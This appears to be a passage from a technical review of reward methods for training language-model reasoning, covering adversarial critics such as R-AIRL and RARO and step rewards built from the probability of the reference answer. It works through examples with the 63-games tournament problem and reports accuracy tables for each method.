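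The critic estimates the probability D that a token, read with everything before it, belongs to good reasoning. The reward is

ln(D / (1 − D))

which is 0 when D is 0.5 and about 2.2 when D is 0.9. Training alternates between the two models. The model writes eight solutions per problem, the critic learns from a mixture of new and stored solutions, and GRPO then updates the model using the critic's scores.

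### The expert's answer as an answer key

R-AIRL removes the need for step labels, but when it sorts model text by whether the final answer matches the expert's, it still needs answers that a program can compare. This matching is an outcome test. On GSM8K, the expert's answer is the one in the answer key, so R-AIRL has access to the same information as ordinary outcome training. Fanconi and colleagues also needed correct answers to choose which version of each model to test, because they chose by accuracy on held-out problems. If the answers were legal opinions, hardly any two would match exactly, so nearly all model text would land in the bad set and the critic could go back to separating the sets by style.

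The matching rule puts a complete elimination argument that ends in 63 into the good set, along with flawed reasoning that happens to end in 63. If a subtraction error makes the elimination argument end in 62, the whole solution goes into the bad set, including its sound opening.

The score of an opening step depends on how often the model reaches the expert's answer from it. If only the model writes a certain opening, the critic's best estimate of D is the share of solutions with that opening that match the expert's answer, leaving aside how training balances the two sets. This share is the step value when the model completes its own steps. In the earlier example, the model succeeds 90% of the time after the usual step and 50% after the unusual one, so their rewards would be about 2.2 and 0. The unusual step scores lower even though the critic doesn't require it to resemble anything.

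Similarity rewards give too much credit to false steps that closely resemble correct ones. R-AIRL addresses this by using corrupted copies of correct steps, such as "The first round has 33 games", as examples of bad reasoning.

In a test on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy was 31% without the matching rule and 56% with it. The rule also raised the correlation between reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding corrupted copies raised the correlation to 0.54 but hardly changed accuracy, so most of the benefit in training came from the outcome test.

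### What the token-level result shows

Fanconi and colleagues compared three versions of the reward, in which the critic scored only the last token, every fifteenth token, or every token. The table gives GSM8K accuracy for each version, as well as for ordinary imitation of the expert solutions and training on a real answer check.

| Model | Imitation | Last token | Every 15th token | Every token | Answer check |
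|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 78.8% | 38.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 67.6% | 64.6% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 87.8% | 89.6% | 91.6% |

Grade-school mathematics was the most favourable of the three subjects for R-AIRL. Across all three, the best version of R-AIRL beat imitation in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, though picking the best of three versions after seeing the results overstates its advantage. On medical questions, it beat imitation by only about two points for the Qwen models, with margins of error of similar size, and did worse than imitation for Llama.

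Qwen3-4B reached 89.6% with the same kind of reward that produced the 38.4%, so penalizing every departure from the expert's reasoning may not explain the lower score. Fanconi and colleagues attribute it to instability, because judging every token gives the critic more chances to make mistakes, which make the rewards noisier. Their training procedure also averages the token rewards into one score and applies it to the whole solution, so a low score for "Each game removes one player" would lower the average without singling out that step. The critic may still be biased against sound departures, but this experiment didn't measure how it scored them.

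The critic was better at locating errors. Fanconi and colleagues took solutions with correct answers, changed one operator or number in the reasoning, and looked for the sharpest fall in reward. In the best case, the fall came within seven tokens of the error 86.1% of the time, but that critic scored blocks of 15 tokens, so chance would give about 56%. A critic that scored every token reached 80.6%, compared with about 33% by chance, which is arguably the more impressive result.

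The critic had seen these same kinds of error in training. A useful control would replace a step with a sound but unusual one and check whether the reward falls there too. If it does fall, the critic is responding to unusualness as well as to errors.

### Comparing answers without reading the reasoning

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, also train a model against a critic, but their critic never reads the model's reasoning. In their method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), the critic receives a question and two answers, one from the expert and one from the model, and must identify the expert's answer or declare a tie. A single language model both writes the answers and acts as the critic.

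For mathematics, the critic receives a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0.55 for declaring a tie and 0 for choosing the wrong answer. A tie is therefore its best choice unless it has more than a 55% chance of being right. The model that wrote the other answer receives 1 if the critic picks that answer as the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

Cai and colleagues discarded the worked solutions in their mathematics dataset, DeepMath, and kept only the final answers. If both answers to the tournament problem are 63, the critic cannot distinguish a solution that counted by rounds from one that counted the eliminated players. It also has no answer key, so it may need to solve the problem itself. In one example, it works out an integral, gets π and picks the answer that matches.

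The table shows accuracy on DeepMath and on Countdown, a version of the game described earlier, in which the player makes 24 from four numbers. In the poetry test, GPT-5 judged whether the model's poem was better than the expert's. The Countdown model had 1.5 billion parameters and the other models had 7 billion.

| Training | Countdown | DeepMath | Wins against expert poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
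| Imitation | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Probability of the expert's answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Real answer check | 57.7% | 66.2% | Not available |

Countdown is the most relevant to unusual answers because many sets of numbers have several solutions. A critic that always favoured the expert's expression would deny credit to correct alternatives. RARO came within 3.3 points of a real answer check, which suggests this was not a serious problem there. But arithmetic is easy to verify. On DeepMath, where checking can be as hard as solving, the gap was 8.7 points.

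The model is no longer free to choose its route when the answer includes the reasoning. If the task is to explain why there are 63 games, the critic's input includes the explanation. The critic may be prompted to pick the better answer, but its reward depends on identifying the expert's. If experts usually count rounds, an elimination argument is a clue that the model wrote the answer. When the critic is confident enough of this, it can expect the most reward from attributing that answer to the model, even if both explanations are valid.

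During training on poetry, rewards swung up and down, and Cai and colleagues say it remains important to find out whether the swings reflect several equally valid styles or instability. They also found that the critic could prefer very different answers at different points in training. A related problem occurred on DeepMath, where the model cycled through tricks that the critic had forgotten. Storing old answers and showing them to the critic again reduced this cycling.

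Each RARO training step took 15–32% longer than a step with a real answer check, and RARO also needed more steps on Countdown. It is still the most promising of these methods for open-ended work, since it was the only one in the comparison to improve the poems substantially.

### Scoring a step by the probability of the answer

A known answer can also grade a step without rollouts. A program places the reference answer directly after the prefix and computes the probability that the model would write it there. The step's score is the change in the logarithm of this probability:

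ln P(answer after the step) − ln P(answer before the step)

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that if a model has finished reasoning and samples an answer many times, the share of exact matches approaches the probability the model assigns to the reference answer. Computing that probability directly removes the random error from sampling. But a rollout lets the model continue reasoning before it answers, while a score computed mid-solution measures how well the model could answer if it had to stop there.

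The difference matters for unusual steps. After "Each game removes one player", a solver that has learned this idea may immediately give 63 a high probability. Another may have to write two more lines first. Its rollouts would still reach 63, but the probability of 63 might not rise until after those lines, so the opening step would get no credit.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, partly avoid this problem. They divide a solution into pieces of about 350 tokens and reward a piece only if it raises the answer's log-probability above its previous maximum. Suppose the answer is a single token whose probability starts at 0.2, falls to 0.1 after an unusual opening, and then rises to 0.18 and 0.8. The three rewards are 0, 0 and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the initial drop is not penalized. Each piece also gets credit for later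 gains, so the opening shares in the 1.39.

However, they aim to shorten solutions, so a correct solution gets a penalty if it is longer than the typical correct one. Most of the penalty falls on the pieces that help least at the time. In this example, with the formula's temperature set to 1, the unusual opening would receive 72% of it.

Li and colleagues found that most pieces contributed little or nothing by this measure. Their full method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 47.7% to 53.4% and made its responses 64% shorter. With the step rewards alone, accuracy fell to 45.4%. The full method also rewards correct final answers, so those answers still have to be checked.

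### How answer probability compares with rollouts

Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. Their score measures how much a step raises the log-probability of the right answer, minus the average rise for several wrong answers. Subtracting the average corrects for steps that make every number more likely, for instance by making it clear that the answer is a number. If 63 is the right answer and 64 is the only wrong one used, the score is zero when both probabilities double, and 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, when the probability of 63 doubles and that of 64 halves.

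The resulting reward model ranked a correct step above an incorrect one 76.5% of the time when the wrong answers were included, but only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance, when they were left out.

The main advantage over rollouts is efficiency. For the same solutions, Lee and colleagues' method took 84% less time than eight rollouts per step and generated 98% fewer tokens. It also led to a higher F1 score on ProcessBench, 34.6 compared with 27.7.

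The improvement came from finding more errors, but the model trained on answer probabilities also rejected more sound solutions. On Omni-MATH, it accepted 42.3% of error-free solutions, compared with 53.9% for the model trained on rollouts. On GSM8K, it accepted 79.8%, compared with 85.0%. Lee and colleagues chose the cutoffs that gave the best F1 score, so a more lenient cutoff would change these rates. Still, the increase in false alarms is a bad sign for protecting unusual solutions.

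Lee and colleagues found the scores noisy at the start of a solution, when the model is still far from the answer. This is often where an unusual route departs from the usual one. Because of the noise, Lee and colleagues tried using rollouts for the first step and probabilities for the rest. The F1 score rose to 36.8 with 82% fewer generated tokens than full rollouts, but the share of error-free Omni-MATH solutions accepted stayed at about 42%.

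Like rollout labels, answer probabilities depend on the model that produces them, but they measure whether that model can already predict the answer. They also depend on the wording of the prompt, so Lee and colleagues average over four versions. The method kept its advantage on ProcessBench when much smaller models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, produced the labels. This result makes the method practical, but it doesn't show that a small model can correctly label a useful idea that it can't use itself.

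### When the reference answer is a long text

Answer probabilities require a reference answer but no program to decide whether another answer is equivalent. They can therefore be applied to proofs and essays, but long texts have tiny probabilities. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that rewards based on such probabilities produced no useful learning on long answers, including proofs.

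Taking the logarithm of the probabilities makes them manageable. In their tests on long answers, log-probability rewards did about as well as plain imitation, but the model's reasoning shrank until little remained. The reward did not encourage reasoning on these answers, whether conventional or unconventional.

Wording is also a problem. *RLPR* (2025) found that the probability of a whole answer is too sensitive to small variations such as synonyms. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the one unexpected word lowers their geometric mean to 0.20. *RLPR* uses the ordinary average, here 0.60, which reduces the effect of that word, but the score still depends on a single reference text.

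Having several reference answers helps only if the formula treats them as alternatives. *IG-Search* (2026), which rewards useful searches, subtracts the answer's log-probability given random documents from its log-probability given the retrieved ones, and averages the difference over the valid answers. Suppose two valid one-word answers each have a probability of 0.1 with random documents. With the retrieved documents, one probability rises to 0.8 and the other falls to 0.01. The model's chance of giving a valid answer rises from 0.2 to 0.81, but the average score is −0.11. Adding the probabilities before taking the logarithm would give +1.40.

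*P2S* (2026) instead derives step rewards from the model's own probabilities and a synthesized "gold" chain of reasoning. This gives more detailed feedback on general and medical questions, but it again ties the rewards to a reference line of reasoning.

Even without a reference route, scoring again favours resemblance to the reference when the answer itself is an argument. Suppose the reference explanation of the 63 games counts rounds. A model that reasons about eliminated players is less likely to write that explanation, so its score falls as its own argument gets clearer. RARO's critic could at least declare the two explanations a tie.
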